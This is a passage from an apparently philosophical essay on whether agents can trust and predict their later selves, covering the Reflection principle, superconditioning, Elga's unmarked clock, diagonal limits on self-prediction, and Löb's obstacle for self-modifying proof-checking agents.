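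In the lunch example, eating indoors gets 3.5 from clear mornings and 3.5 from cloudy ones, for a total of 7. The picnic gets 4 from clear mornings and 1 from cloudy ones, for a total of 5. Eating indoors is therefore the best single act, but picnicking on clear mornings and eating indoors on cloudy ones gives 4 + 3.5 = 7.5.

Skyrms points out that the proof assumes that gathering the evidence won't spoil the options, as testing a match by lighting it would. It also assumes that the agent is certain she will condition on the result and then choose the best act. This second assumption fails for the woman who overreacts to the sky. On a clear morning her credence in rain will drop to 0.2 and she will choose the picnic. But her present credence in rain given a clear morning is 0.4, so she now expects only 6 from that choice. On a cloudy morning she will stay indoors and get 7. She therefore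 expects 6.5 if she looks and 7 if she doesn't, so she would do better to refuse the free look.

The theorem also fails under evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by how well things are likely to go given that one performs them. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's Problem is right 90% of the time, even about people who look inside the opaque box before choosing. If an agent who follows this theory doesn't look, she will take only the opaque box and expect $900,000. If she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, because doing so then gets her an extra $1,000. But people who take both boxes usually find the opaque one empty, so she expects only $101,000 from looking and refuses to look. One could blame evidential decision theory rather than the theorem, though Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that Good's theorem may be false. They argue that the right advice is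 to make one's act depend on the answer to a question, and that gathering free evidence is rational only when it is a way of doing that.

### From evidence to black boxes

Good's proof needs a list of possible results, which a black-box learner does not have. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the proof to people who follow Jeffrey's rule, and Skyrms later removed the need for that rule. He replaced each experimental result with a statement of the form "my later credences will be p". If the agent obeys the Reflection principle, her present credences conditional on that statement are p. So the act that will look best to her when she holds p is also the best act by her present credences conditional on that statement. The rest of Good's proof then applies unchanged. The man in the dim room can therefore have good reason to look at the chair, even if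 he could never say what he learned by looking.

This argument requires the conditional form of the Reflection principle, because the woman who overreacts satisfies the expectation form and still expects to make a worse decision after looking.

Conversely, according to Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, the Reflection principle follows if we require that learning lead an agent to expect better decisions. It also follows if we require that learning raise her expected accuracy, as Huttegger (2013) argued in detail in *In Defense of Reflection*. So the principle is a plausible test of whether a person regards a coming change in her beliefs as learning.

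The agent can treat the cause of her new credences as a black box, but Huttegger points out that she must already be able to express every proposition they will be about, and her picture of the possible worlds must include what she will believe in each. Skyrms also meant his result to cover learning by thought alone, but it does so only in part, because the proof assumes that her credences obey the probability axioms, which rule out logical uncertainty.

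### When a shift of belief could have been conditioning

Even if a person can't say what she learned, there might be a proposition, in some richer language than hers, that would have justified the change. Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell worked out in 1982 when this is possible. A shift from P to P′ can be represented as conditioning in a larger space of possibilities if and only if there is a number B ≥ 1 such that

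P′(w) ≤ B × P(w) for every world w,

where a world is a complete way things could be, as far as the agent's own language can describe it. Philosophers call this representation superconditioning. With finitely many worlds, the condition only forbids her to give positive credence to a world that she had ruled out. A person whose credence in flying jumps from 0.001 to 0.99 can meet it with B = 990, since a sufficiently rare message could have had that effect on a reasonable person.

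The test is this lenient because it looks at only one outcome. Huttegger extended it to the whole set of credences P₁ to Pₙ that an agent might come to hold. All the possible shifts can be represented together, as conditioning on whichever member of a list of mutually exclusive propositions is true, if and only if there are weights B₁ to Bₙ, none negative and adding up to 1, such that

P(w) = Σᵢ Bᵢ × Pᵢ(w) for every world w.

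Someone who is certain to take LSQ fails this test, because her only possible later credence in flying is 0.99, and a weighted average of that single value cannot equal 0.001.

Huttegger proves that such weights are enough by building the larger space. He splits each world w into n copies, labeled 1 to n, and gives copy i a probability of Bᵢ × Pᵢ(w). Suppose a woman's credence in rain is 0.5 and will move to 0.8 or 0.2. With weights of 1/2, copies 1 and 2 of the rainy world get probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and copies 1 and 2 of the dry world get 0.1 and 0.4. If she learns that the label is 1, her credence in rain rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 0.8.

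These numbers also fit the woman who overreacts, so she passes the test as long as we describe worlds only by whether it rains. She fails if we also describe the sky. Her credence in a cloudy morning followed by rain is 0.3. She will raise it to 0.8 if she sees clouds and lower it to 0 if she doesn't, and the weights must both be 1/2 because clouds and clear skies are equally likely. The weighted average is therefore 0.4, which doesn't match her credence of 0.3. Passing the test for a coarse description of the world is little evidence that one's learning is sound. Huttegger treats superconditioning as necessary for rational learning but not sufficient, since the propositions in the larger space may be mathematical artefacts that correspond to no real evidence.

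### The unmarked clock

An agent can also be unsure what her credences are, or what they ought to be. Elga (2013), in *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle*, considers someone who glances at an unmarked clock whose minute hand moves in one-minute jumps. If the clock reads 12:17, she should be 99% confident that the time is within a minute of 12:17 and divide her credence about equally among 12:16, 12:17 and 12:18. If it reads 12:18, she should divide it among 12:17, 12:18 and 12:19. What she ought to believe therefore depends on the clock's exact reading, which she can't make out.

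Let H be the claim that the time is within a minute of 12:17, and round the 99% up to certainty. If the clock reads 12:17, her credence in H should be 1. If it reads 12:16 or 12:18, it should be only 2/3. So when it does read 12:17, she is rightly certain of H while thinking that her certainty is probably too high and definitely not too low. That looks like a defect, and the principle that Elga calls Rational Reflection forbids it:

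P(H | P′ is ideal) = P′(H).

Here P′ is any set of credences that might be the perfectly rational one for her. Under the rule, her credence in H should be the average of the three candidate values, which is 7/9, even though H is true at all three times she considers possible.

The problem is not limited to the clock example. If H is the claim "P′ is ideal", the left-hand side is 1, so P′ must also give credence 1 to the claim that P′ is ideal. The same holds for every other candidate, so only someone who is sure that rationality requires certainty about what is rational can satisfy the rule. An expert who is not certain that it is ideal is called modest, and no one can use this rule to defer to an expert who might be modest.

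McCutcheon (2018), in *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, objects that criticisms based on the clock overlook that ideal agents are subject only to random error, not systematic error. But Elga supports modesty with another case, in which ground control warns a pilot that there is a 99% chance he will soon be short of oxygen, which would make his credences slightly irrational without his noticing. Although his air stays normal, he should still doubt that his credences are ideal, because he has no grounds for dismissing the warning.

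Elga's remedy is to notice that "P′ is ideal" is itself information, which a modest expert lacks. The agent should adopt the credences that the expert would have after learning it:

P(H | P′ is ideal) = P′(H | P′ is ideal).

This gives the right answer for the clock. If the credences suited to 12:18 are ideal, then the time is 12:18, and anyone who learned this would be certain of H. The same holds for 12:16 and 12:17, so the average is 1.

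### Trusting a modest expert

Elga's principle constrains what the agent thinks of an expert who has been told that it is the expert. It barely constrains what she thinks of the expert's actual opinions. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein et al., 2021) illustrates this with two possible states, a and b, to which the agent gives equal credence. In state a the expert's credence in a is 0.2, and in state b its credence in b is 0.2. The agent satisfies Elga's principle, because learning which credences are the expert's would reveal the state. Yet she knows that the expert gives more credence to the false state in either case, so she would be sure to lose an even-money bet if she let it choose her side. The example also passes Huttegger's superconditioning test, since her credence of 0.5 in a is the average of the expert's two possible credences in a, 0.2 and 0.8.

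The unmarked clock has the same fault on some questions. Suppose someone will bet on whether the minute shown is even or odd. If the clock shows 12:17, her glance leaves her with credence 1/3 in each of 12:16, 12:17 and 12:18, so she thinks the minute is twice as likely to be even as odd. If it shows 12:18, she thinks the minute is twice as likely to be odd. She would bet on the wrong side every time, and would do better to choose a side without looking. Huttegger argues that situations like this, in which the possible bodies of evidence overlap, may not count as learning overall.

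Kevin Dorst had proposed a condition called Trust in *Evidence* (2020), to formalise the platitude that what the evidence supports is likely to be true. In its simplest form it is

P(A | P′(A) ≥ t) ≥ t.

Given that the expert is at least 80% confident of A, for example, the agent should be at least 80% confident of A too. The inequality allows for a modest expert, one that may not know how confident it is. Learning that it is at least 80% confident of A should only make such an expert more confident of A. The expert with credences of 0.2 fails this test, because the agent knows that a is false whenever this expert is 80% confident of it. The full condition applies the same rule to credences conditional on any further claim.

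Dorst conjectured that an agent who satisfies Trust would always be willing to let the expert make her decisions. Dorst and colleagues found a counterexample with three possible states, to which the agent gives credences of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. She satisfies Trust, but in every state the expert would accept a bet that pays 29 in the first state, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third. The agent expects this bet to lose 0.26.

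They therefore strengthened the condition so that it covers estimates of any quantity X, such as the payoff of a bet, as well as credences. If E is the agent's estimate and E′ the expert's, the stronger condition, Total Trust, is

E(X | E′(X) ≥ t) ≥ t.

Dorst and colleagues proved that Total Trust holds if and only if, for every possible decision, the agent expects to do at least as well by acting on the expert's credences as by choosing for herself. Total Trust also holds if and only if she expects the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as her own, on any reasonable measure. If the expert is her later self, Total Trust gives the conclusion of Good's theorem without assuming that she will know her own credences. If she is certain that she will know them, Total Trust reduces to the Reflection principle.

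An agent can have good reason to trust a modest later self even when her present credence differs from the later credence she expects. Suppose she gives a and b credence 0.5 each, and expects to be 90% confident of a if a is true and 80% confident of b if b is true. She will be closer to the truth in both cases, so she should gladly let her later self decide. But her expected later credence in a is the average of 0.9 and 0.2, or 0.55, rather than 0.5. So even the expectation form of the Reflection principle is too strict when an agent may be unsure of her own later credences.

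Dorst and colleagues show that no bookie can guarantee a profit from such an agent with bets whose terms are fixed in advance. Other philosophers have found ways to exploit some modest agents by charging whatever price the agent thinks is fair at the time. Dorst and colleagues doubt that this reveals irrationality, because a bet whose price differs between states is a different option in each. Their reply seems reasonable, since a bookie who can set such prices already knows something about the agent's credences that she doesn't.

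### Learning a new concept

All these conditions concern propositions that the agent can already express. The chemist of 1890 had no credence about the atomic nucleus for any later credence to match. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for people who become aware of new possibilities. If A and B are possibilities that the agent had already considered, and neither has credence 0, their relative credences should stay the same:

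P′(A) / P′(B) = P(A) / P(B).

Suppose the chemist gives a credence of 2/3 to the theory that atoms are solid balls and 1/3 to the theory that they are vortices in the ether. She then thinks of the theory that atoms have a nucleus and gives it 0.4. Under the rule, she reduces the other two to 0.4 and 0.2. Karni and Vierø called this reverse Bayesianism because it adds possibilities and scales down the old ones in proportion, while conditioning removes possibilities and scales up the rest. The rule does not determine how much credence the new theory should get.

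Karni and Vierø later extended their theory to agents who suspect there are things they haven't thought of, and who give some probability to discovering an outcome they cannot yet describe. The chemist might judge from the history of her subject that there is an even chance of a wholly new theory of the atom within thirty years. This could be a good reason to keep her options open. If she also accepts reverse Bayesianism, she can predict that she will still think solid balls twice as likely as vortices, unless new evidence bears on the two theories.

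The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson deny that these ratios must stay fixed. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Someone then suggests that they were planning a surprise party for your birthday. This had not occurred to you, and you now think it more likely that they are just good friends. Suppose your credences were 0.8 for an affair and 0.2 for friendship, and they become 0.4 for an affair, 0.5 for friends planning a party and 0.1 for friends with no such plan. The odds of an affair against friendship have fallen from 4:1 to 2:3, though you have seen nothing new.

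A defender could answer that the old hypothesis was really "friends with no party to plan", and that the odds of an affair against that are still 4 to 1. But you couldn't have described it that way beforehand, because you hadn't thought of a party. So under this defense, you can't use the rule to predict which of your ratios will stay the same.

Steele and Stefánsson also describe someone choosing a film who doesn't know whether it will be a thriller or a comedy, or whether it will be in French or German. She then realises that her enjoyment will also depend on how difficult the language is. She knows the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so the language is probably easy, and because she associates easy language with thrillers, she now thinks a thriller more likely. One could separate gaining the concept of difficulty from drawing a conclusion based on what she knows about the owner, and apply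 reverse Bayesianism only to the first step. That would keep the rule intact but make it much less useful for self-prediction, because a person who can't foresee a concept can't foresee which facts she already knows will become relevant. Steele and Stefánsson accept that people can learn to recognise situations in which they are likely to have overlooked something. This foresight is more modest, but it seems better supported than a forecast of fixed ratios.

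### Looking back after forgetting

Forgetting takes an agent the other way, to a worse position than the one she started from. Wolfgang Spohn proposes that she should then defer to her earlier self. If P is her earlier set of credences and P′ her later one, and the earlier one was better, then

P′(A | my earlier credences were P) = P(A).

Talbott's diner will one day give a credence of only 0.1 to having eaten spaghetti tonight. If she then finds a diary entry showing that she was certain of it at the time, she should become certain again. Without the diary, her credence should be the average of the credences she might have had, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. The traveller who has reached Shangri-La thinks she is equally likely to have once been certain of the mountain route or of the sea route, so her credence of 1/2 in each is correct.

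Spohn combines this with the Reflection principle into a single rule, under which an agent always defers to whichever of the two sets of credences she judges better. If she thinks tomorrow's credences will be worse, as with LSQ, she should ignore them tonight. The rule gives no answer when she forgets some things and then learns others, because neither her first nor her last state is better overall. She would have to work out what she would have believed had she learned without forgetting, and Spohn has no general method for that.

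Huttegger's work on superconditioning sets a limit on how much an agent's beliefs at different times can differ through forgetting. Suppose her credence in A will be 0.6 or 0.9 at noon and 0.2 or 0.5 in the evening. She cannot have reached both sets of values by conditioning a single prior on the evidence she had at each time, even if she forgot some of it by evening. The prior would have to be an average of the noon values, so at least 0.6, and also an average of the evening values, so at most 0.5. She would be sure to favour a bet on A at a price of 0.55 at noon and the other side of that bet in the evening. The diner passes this test, since her credence in spaghetti was 0.1 before she knew what was for dinner, became 1 or 0 at the table, and will eventually return to 0.1.

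### What an agent can check in advance

An agent who knows her present credences can check whether they satisfy the Reflection principle, Huttegger's weighted average or Trust. She needs to list the credences she might come to hold and specify, for each world she can describe, how likely it is and which of those credences she would hold in it. She can then calculate the answer, and Dorst and colleagues wrote software that does this for Trust in small models. Total Trust is harder to check by hand because it covers every quantity she might estimate, but one bet she would regret letting her later self take is enough to show that it fails. Elga's principle also requires her to know what each candidate expert would believe on learning that it was the expert.

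Passing these checks shows only that she trusts her later self. To find out whether that self will deserve the trust, she needs a record of her past judgements. She can't check reverse Bayesianism for a particular concept until she has the concept, but she can adopt the rule now and compare her old and new probability ratios later. If she expects to forget things, she has to judge in advance whether her present or later self will be better informed. If it is her present self, she can write down what she believes and why, so that her later self can defer to the record.

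## Proofs that complete self-prediction is impossible

An agent who trusts her later self may still want to know exactly what that self will believe and do. Several proofs show that no agent can always know this. Most use the same construction, a process that works out what someone has predicted about it and then does the opposite. The proofs differ in what they assume about the predictor, and most rule out less than their informal statements suggest.

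### A program that does the opposite

Suppose someone claims to have written a program P that can predict every program. Given any program's code, P always stops, and it outputs 1 if that program will output 1 and 0 if it won't. We can defeat P with a contrary program D, which works in three steps:

1. D obtains a copy of its own code.
2. D runs P on that code.
3. D outputs 0 if P's output was 1, and 1 if P's output was 0.

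Since P always stops, so does D, and P's prediction about D is wrong in both cases. This is called a diagonal argument.

Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 justifies the first step by showing that a program can use its own code without containing an endless series of nested copies. As *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) restates it, for any computable function f that turns programs into programs, there is a program e that behaves as f(e) does. Let f(x) be the program that runs P on x and outputs the opposite of P's answer. Then e behaves like f(e), which runs P on e and outputs the opposite, as D must.

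An agent can contain a description of itself, which may be much smaller than the agent, but it cannot contain a complete copy of itself as one of its parts. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* adds that a system given such a description can simulate itself, but that in general it cannot obtain one by inspecting itself. People have to rely on inspection, so they are in a worse position than D.

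The argument assumes that P is computable, that it always gives an answer and that D can run it. It rules out a P that is right about every program, but it doesn't show that any single program is unpredictable to every predictor. A second predictor could get D right by running P and reversing the result, though it would then fail on a program built to contradict it. P could also avoid error by sometimes declining to answer. In *A Turing test for free will*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2013) starts from Alan Turing's proof that no program can always tell whether another will halt. He concludes that someone asked about her own future decisions must sometimes answer wrongly or say "I don't know". Better methods can make this less frequent but can't eliminate it.

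### Predictions that have to arrive in time

Turing's proof puts no time limit on programs. Lloyd covers decisions with a deadline by adapting a theorem that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. Lloyd counts a failure to answer by the deadline as "no".

Suppose the deadline is one million steps, and a predictor always reports within 900,000 steps whether a given program will output "yes" in time. A program can run this predictor on its own code and output the opposite of the prediction. If the rest of its work takes fewer than 100,000 steps, it meets the deadline and the prediction is wrong.

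Now suppose the predictor may take several million steps. It can run the contrary program for a million steps and report what happened. The contrary program can't finish running this slower predictor before its own deadline, so it outputs nothing. That counts as "no", which is what the predictor correctly reports. The proof therefore rules out a method that predicts every such program correctly within the time those programs are allowed. It doesn't rule out slower methods, or faster ones that work only for some programs.

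Lloyd goes further and concludes that nobody can predict a person's decision with less effort than she puts into making it. His proof shows this only for some decisions, and he gives a counterexample himself. At a restaurant in Santa Fe, he used to study the menu at length, feeling that he might order anything, but he always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos, and his wife knew in advance that he would.

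The stronger conclusion would follow if human deliberation were computationally irreducible, as Stephen Wolfram has suggested. Predicting an irreducible process requires simulating every step, whereas astronomers can predict a planet's orbit without tracking its molecules. Krumm and Müller (2021) note in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* that Wolfram gave no exact definition, and that it is unclear how many functions satisfy the definition that other researchers later proposed. So it remains a conjecture that human deliberation is irreducible.

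*Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) turns the time argument into a physical procedure. It describes a compiler that takes any deterministic prediction method with a deadline and produces instructions for a quantum device. The device's controller runs the method on a description of those same instructions, and the device then records the outcome that the method did not predict. The final measurement has only one possible result, so the outcome does not depend on quantum randomness.

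### Popper on future knowledge

Karl Popper thought that whole societies face a similar limit. In *The Poverty of Historicism* he attacked theories, such as Marxism, that are supposed to predict the course of history. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can predict this growth by scientific methods, so nobody can predict the course of history either. If we could say today what we will discover tomorrow, we would already have discovered it. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes him as calling the claim about knowledge "convincing in itself".

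This argument applies to knowledge but not to belief. Someone who is about to take the drug LSQ can predict that she will believe she can fly, because she doesn't expect the belief to be true. When an agent does trust her later self, Popper's point is the extreme case of the Reflection principle, in which the later credence is 1. She may still know a lot about what she will learn, as the coin agent does. A chemist in 1890 could safely have predicted that someone would measure atomic weights more precisely within thirty years, although she couldn't have given the figures.

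So Popper's argument rules out predicting the content of a discovery without also making the discovery. It doesn't limit how early anyone can make the discovery, and a teacher can still predict what her pupils will learn. A historicist could also reply that the broad course of history doesn't depend on the details of what scientists find.

In 1950, Popper offered a more technical argument, based on Kurt Gödel's theorem that a consistent system of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. He argued that a computer cannot predict whether it will later be able to tell if its information at that point is consistent. But its builders could program it to return an error message whenever that question comes up, and the computer could easily predict that message.

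### MacKay on predictions shown to the chooser

The brain researcher Donald MacKay began arguing in 1960 that people's choices are open to them in an important sense even if physics determines everything they do. Suppose a scientist has a complete description of a man's brain and calculates what he will choose. If she shows him the result and he believes it, his brain changes, and her description is out of date. She could allow for this change in advance, but her new prediction would be accurate only if he believed it. MacKay concluded that no such prediction has a claim to the man's unconditional assent, which means, as the philosophy blog The Grice Club (2011) explains, that there is no prediction he would be correct to believe and mistaken to disbelieve.

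The argument works for a complete description of the man's brain, but often fails for his choice. If he will vote for the same party whatever anyone tells him, a prediction that he will do so is true whether or not he believes it. A prediction can also take account of its own effect. If someone likes to order whatever his friends expect, he will prove them right when they tell him their prediction. The scientist is certain to fail only with a man who always does the opposite of what she announces, and even then a third person who keeps quiet can predict both her announcement and his choice. An electronic circuit that reverses its input behaves the same way as this man, so this kind of unpredictability is poor evidence of free will.

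### Wolpert's limits on inference

The physicist David Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, makes no assumptions about how a predictor works or how fast it is. He starts with the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. A device within the universe has a setup, X, which includes its program and the question it has to answer, and a conclusion, Y, which is either yes or no. The device infers a quantity Γ if, for every value γ that Γ could take, there is a setup x such that

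in every history where X = x, Y is "yes" if Γ = γ and "no" otherwise.

For any γ, someone can set up the device so that it must answer "Is Γ equal to γ?" correctly.

Now let Γ be the device's own conclusion. Either answer to the question "Is your conclusion yes?" is correct. But "Is your conclusion no?" has no correct answer, because if the device answers "yes", its conclusion is not "no", and if it answers "no", its conclusion is "no" after all. So no device can infer its own conclusion. This is a version of the paradox of Epimenides, the Cretan who said that all Cretans are liars. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), a later paper by Wolpert, presents his results as extensions of that paradox.

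The question can also be about the future. Each state the universe could be in at noon with the device displaying "yes" leads to some state at one o'clock, and these later states form a set. If different states at noon always lead to different states at one, the device will answer wrongly when asked at noon whether the universe will be outside this set at one. Wolpert concludes that Pierre-Simon Laplace was wrong, in a limited sense, to think that perfect knowledge of the present would let someone predict the future without error. The limit holds even if the device's program includes the correct answer, or the device is more powerful than any computer. According to Wolpert's earlier paper, *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I*, the limit also applies to people, whether they work alone or in groups.

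Wolpert also proves that two devices cannot both infer each other if they are independent, meaning that every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. If two independent devices could infer each other, some setup of the first would make its conclusion match the second's, and some setup of the second would make its conclusion differ from the first's. Since the devices are independent, both setups could occur together, and the two conclusions would have to be both the same and different.

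This result rarely applies to an agent's present and later selves, because today's self usually affects how tomorrow's is set up, so the two are not independent in this sense. If they were, it could not be true both that today's self infallibly predicts tomorrow's conclusions and that tomorrow's self infallibly recalls today's.

These theorems have a limited scope. Wolpert writes that the limits are often irrelevant, and he proves that for any single quantity, there is a device that can infer it. His definition also requires guaranteed correctness, so it doesn't apply to a woman whose predictions about what she will have for dinner are right 99% of the time.

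### Legg on complex predictors

In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam used a diagonal argument against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to formulate a universal method of learning from experience. One natural candidate is a weighted combination of all computable predictors. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) explains that this combination succeeds on any sequence of events that one of its members predicts well, but that it is not itself computable.

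In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg (2006) asked how complex a computable predictor has to be. His predictors see a sequence of 0s and 1s, one symbol at a time, and guess the next symbol. They have unlimited time and memory. A predictor learns to predict a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. Its complexity, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that implements it.

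For any predictor p, he constructs a sequence by always choosing the opposite of p's next guess, so p is wrong at every step. The program that generates this sequence is p with a few extra lines, so the sequence's complexity is at most K(p) + c, where c is a small constant. Now suppose p can learn to predict every sequence of complexity n or less. Since it fails on this one, the sequence must have a complexity greater than n, and therefore

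K(p) > n − c.

This bound is nearly exact, because Legg also describes a predictor only slightly longer than n bits that learns all these sequences. The problem remains if p gives probabilities instead of guesses. The sequence can always continue with the symbol to which p gives the lower probability, so p does no better than random guessing.

The theorem applies to a predictor that has to handle *every* sequence up to a given complexity. An agent with a complexity of one million bits may therefore still be able to predict what she will be like after years of experience have raised her complexity to two million. A predictor that always guesses 0 is extremely simple, yet it will learn to predict a complex sequence made of a billion random digits followed by endless 0s. Similarly, an agent may be able to predict that she will settle into simple habits, however complicated the experiences that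 lead her there. The theorem does rule out a method that would work for every possible later self, if experience could turn her into any of the programs much more complex than she is now.

A deterministic agent that learns only by thinking barely becomes more complex in this sense, because its starting program and the number of steps it has run are enough to specify its later state. Its complexity can grow substantially only if it takes in information from outside.

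Legg also shows that complexity is rarely the obstacle to prediction. A single short predictor can learn every sequence whose nth symbol some program can produce in fewer than 2^n steps, for all n past some point. This covers any agent that acts in a reasonable time. But the predictor works by running every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, so by the agent's 300th action it would need far more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. So an agent trying to predict its later self is much more likely to run out of time than to find that self too complex.

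Another drawback of very powerful predictors is that nobody can verify their power. Each formal system has a complexity limit, n, and cannot prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences up to a complexity higher than n. Legg estimates that n would be around 1,000 for reasonable choices of system.

### The dual-horizon claim

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, claims that an agent cannot, in general, calculate how far ahead it can predict. The paper considers chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. If the agent knows the starting state to within ε, its error after time t is at least Cεe^(λt), where C and λ depend on the system. Its predictions therefore cannot stay within a tolerance of δ for longer than

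T(ε) = (1/λ) log(δ/(Cε)).

For example, if C is 1 and errors double every day, an initial error of one millionth will exceed a tolerance of one thousandth after about ten days.

The paper's central proposition is that no consistent reasoning system can compute the agent's actual horizon for arbitrary chaotic environments. Ganguly only sketches a proof, which appeals to the halting problem on the grounds that the agent would have to check its predictions over arbitrarily long times. But by the standard inequality above, the agent never has to check beyond T(ε), which is ten days in the example. However, it might not know C or λ, and it would have to consider every possible starting state. Either difficulty might make the horizon uncomputable in some environments, but the sketch doesn't show how a method for calculating horizons could be used to decide whether any given program halts, which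 a proof would require.

The sketch also relies on Gödel's theorem about consistency, but this leaves the proposition unproved. An agent doesn't need to prove that its own reasoning is consistent to check an error over ten days, and it could compute its horizon correctly without being able to prove the answer.

A limit of this general kind does hold for arbitrary programs, and the diagonal argument is enough to prove it. Suppose an agent could calculate, for any program, the step at which its first wrong prediction would occur. A contrary program could run this calculation on itself. If the result is step 1, the program does what the agent predicts at step 1, and otherwise it does the opposite at step 1. The calculation is wrong in both cases. But this argument doesn't apply to the weather or any other chaotic system that doesn't run the agent's calculations, and it doesn't support Ganguly's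 conclusion that long chains of reasoning inevitably degrade.

### Predictions that remain possible

An agent can still have useful credences about herself despite these proofs. The worst case is a contrary program that can calculate her credence and then produces whichever output she thinks less likely. Giving each output a credence of 1/2 results in a squared error of 1/4, the lowest she can get, but gives her no information about which output to expect. Most processes don't respond to her credences in this way, and she can often predict those much better, as the coin agent does. If a process can randomise, her credence about it can be exactly right even when the process does respond.

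She can also predict general properties. Anyone who reads D's code can see that it will output 0 or 1 and do nothing else, even if P is the only predictor available. But *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) states a theorem that for every autonomous agent there is at least one property for which no algorithm can always tell whether the agent will ever acquire it. The theorem doesn't imply that this is true of the properties people care about, and designers can often make a property easy to verify by building the system around it. Löb's theorem is a further obstacle for an agent that tries to prove such things about its own later reasoning.

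A prediction can also succeed if the person it is about doesn't know it. Krumm and Müller imagine scanning the brain and flat of a cook named John Smith one evening, then simulating them on a computer locked in a safe to predict what he will make for breakfast. John never sees the prediction, so he can't set out to defy it unless he can work it out himself, as D does by running P. An agent also can't easily hide a prediction from herself, but she could write it down and forget it, or let someone who knows her well make the prediction.

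Finally, a predictor can make mistakes at first and still be right from some point on. Legg's short predictor does this for any process that acts in a reasonable time, because it can run for far longer than the process does. His definition requires only that the mistakes eventually stop, so an agent might never find out that hers have stopped.

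## Proofs about trusting a later self

An agent may be able to prove something general about its later self even when it can't predict what that self will do. For example, a program that blocks any payment above $100, whatever else it computes, can prove by examining its own code that it will never make a larger one, even though it can't tell which payments it will make. Proving that a later self will choose well is harder. By Vinge's principle, the later self's choices may come from reasoning that the present agent has not done, so the agent has to prove that this reasoning will be sound. It is very difficult to prove within a logical system that the system itself is sound.

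### An agent that acts only on proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper on tiling studied agents that take an action only after proving that it is acceptable. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe a version with a fallback action, such as doing nothing, which is unlikely to cause harm. A program called the suggester, which is clever but which its builders don't fully trust, proposes another action together with a proof. The agent then checks that the proof is valid in a fixed formal system, T, and that it establishes

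EU(proposed action) ≥ EU(fallback action),

where EU is the expected utility of an action given what the agent has observed. If the proof passes, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the fallback.

Anyone who believes that T proves only truths can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback, because it takes either the fallback or an action that T has proved to be no worse. This argument doesn't depend on which action is proposed, so even someone who could never have thought of the suggester's proposals can use it.

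Now suppose that one of the agent's options today is to install a new version of itself, built in the same way but with a better suggester. To install it, the agent needs a proof that doing so is no worse than today's fallback. It could try to repeat the argument that justified its own design:

1. Tomorrow's version will take either its own fallback action or an action that T proves to be no worse.
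2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So tomorrow's version will do at least as well as its own fallback.
4. Installing the new version and then taking tomorrow's fallback is no worse than taking today's fallback.
5. So installing the new version is no worse than taking today's fallback.

The agent can prove the first claim by examining the new version's code. The fourth is an assumption about the world that will often be reasonable. The second is the problem, because the agent has to prove it within T.

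### Löb's theorem

Write Prov(A) for the claim that T proves A. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if T proves

Prov(A) → A,

then T proves A itself. T can therefore prove "if T proves A, then A is true" only when it can already prove A.

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself. L is equivalent to "if T proves L, then A", and Kurt Gödel's methods guarantee that such a sentence exists. Suppose T proves Prov(A) → A. Then T can also carry out the following reasoning:

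1. Suppose T proves L.
2. Then T proves "if T proves L, then A", because this is equivalent to L.
3. T also proves "T proves L", because it can verify any proof it contains.
4. From the last two lines, T proves A.
5. Since Prov(A) → A, it follows that A is true.
6. So if T proves L, then A is true. This is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L.
7. Since T has proved L, line 6 gives A.

If A is the claim that 0 = 1, then Prov(A) → A is equivalent to the claim that T is consistent. T could then prove its own consistency only if it also proved that 0 = 1. This is Gödel's theorem that a consistent system cannot prove itself consistent.

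The agent needs Prov(A) → A for every claim of the form "this action is no worse than tomorrow's fallback". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove all of those claims, including the one about the agent wiping its own memory, so T would prove that nothing tomorrow's version could do is worse than the fallback. If T proves only truths, and the fallback is better than at least one alternative, the agent can't complete the argument. It could examine tomorrow's actions one at a time, but then it would have to do its successor's thinking in advance. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this problem the Löbian obstacle. It may force the agent to reject a new version that is obviously safe.

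Real programs can't search for proofs forever, but this limit may not free them from the problem. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gave a version of the theorem for agents with limited resources.

The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. Fallenstein and Soares point out a second difficulty, which arises because the machine's fallback is to go on being a Gödel machine. The machine can't prove that its own proof system is consistent. An inconsistent system could prove anything, so a later version might accept any policy at all, and by luck that could be the best one. Since the machine can't rule this out, it can't prove that any particular rewrite is better than its fallback.

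### Trusting only weaker systems

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discussed a simple way around the obstacle, in which each successor uses a weaker system than its predecessor. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. T₁ adds to T₀ the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds to T₁ the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can trust a successor that uses T₆, because the second line of its argument is now an axiom.

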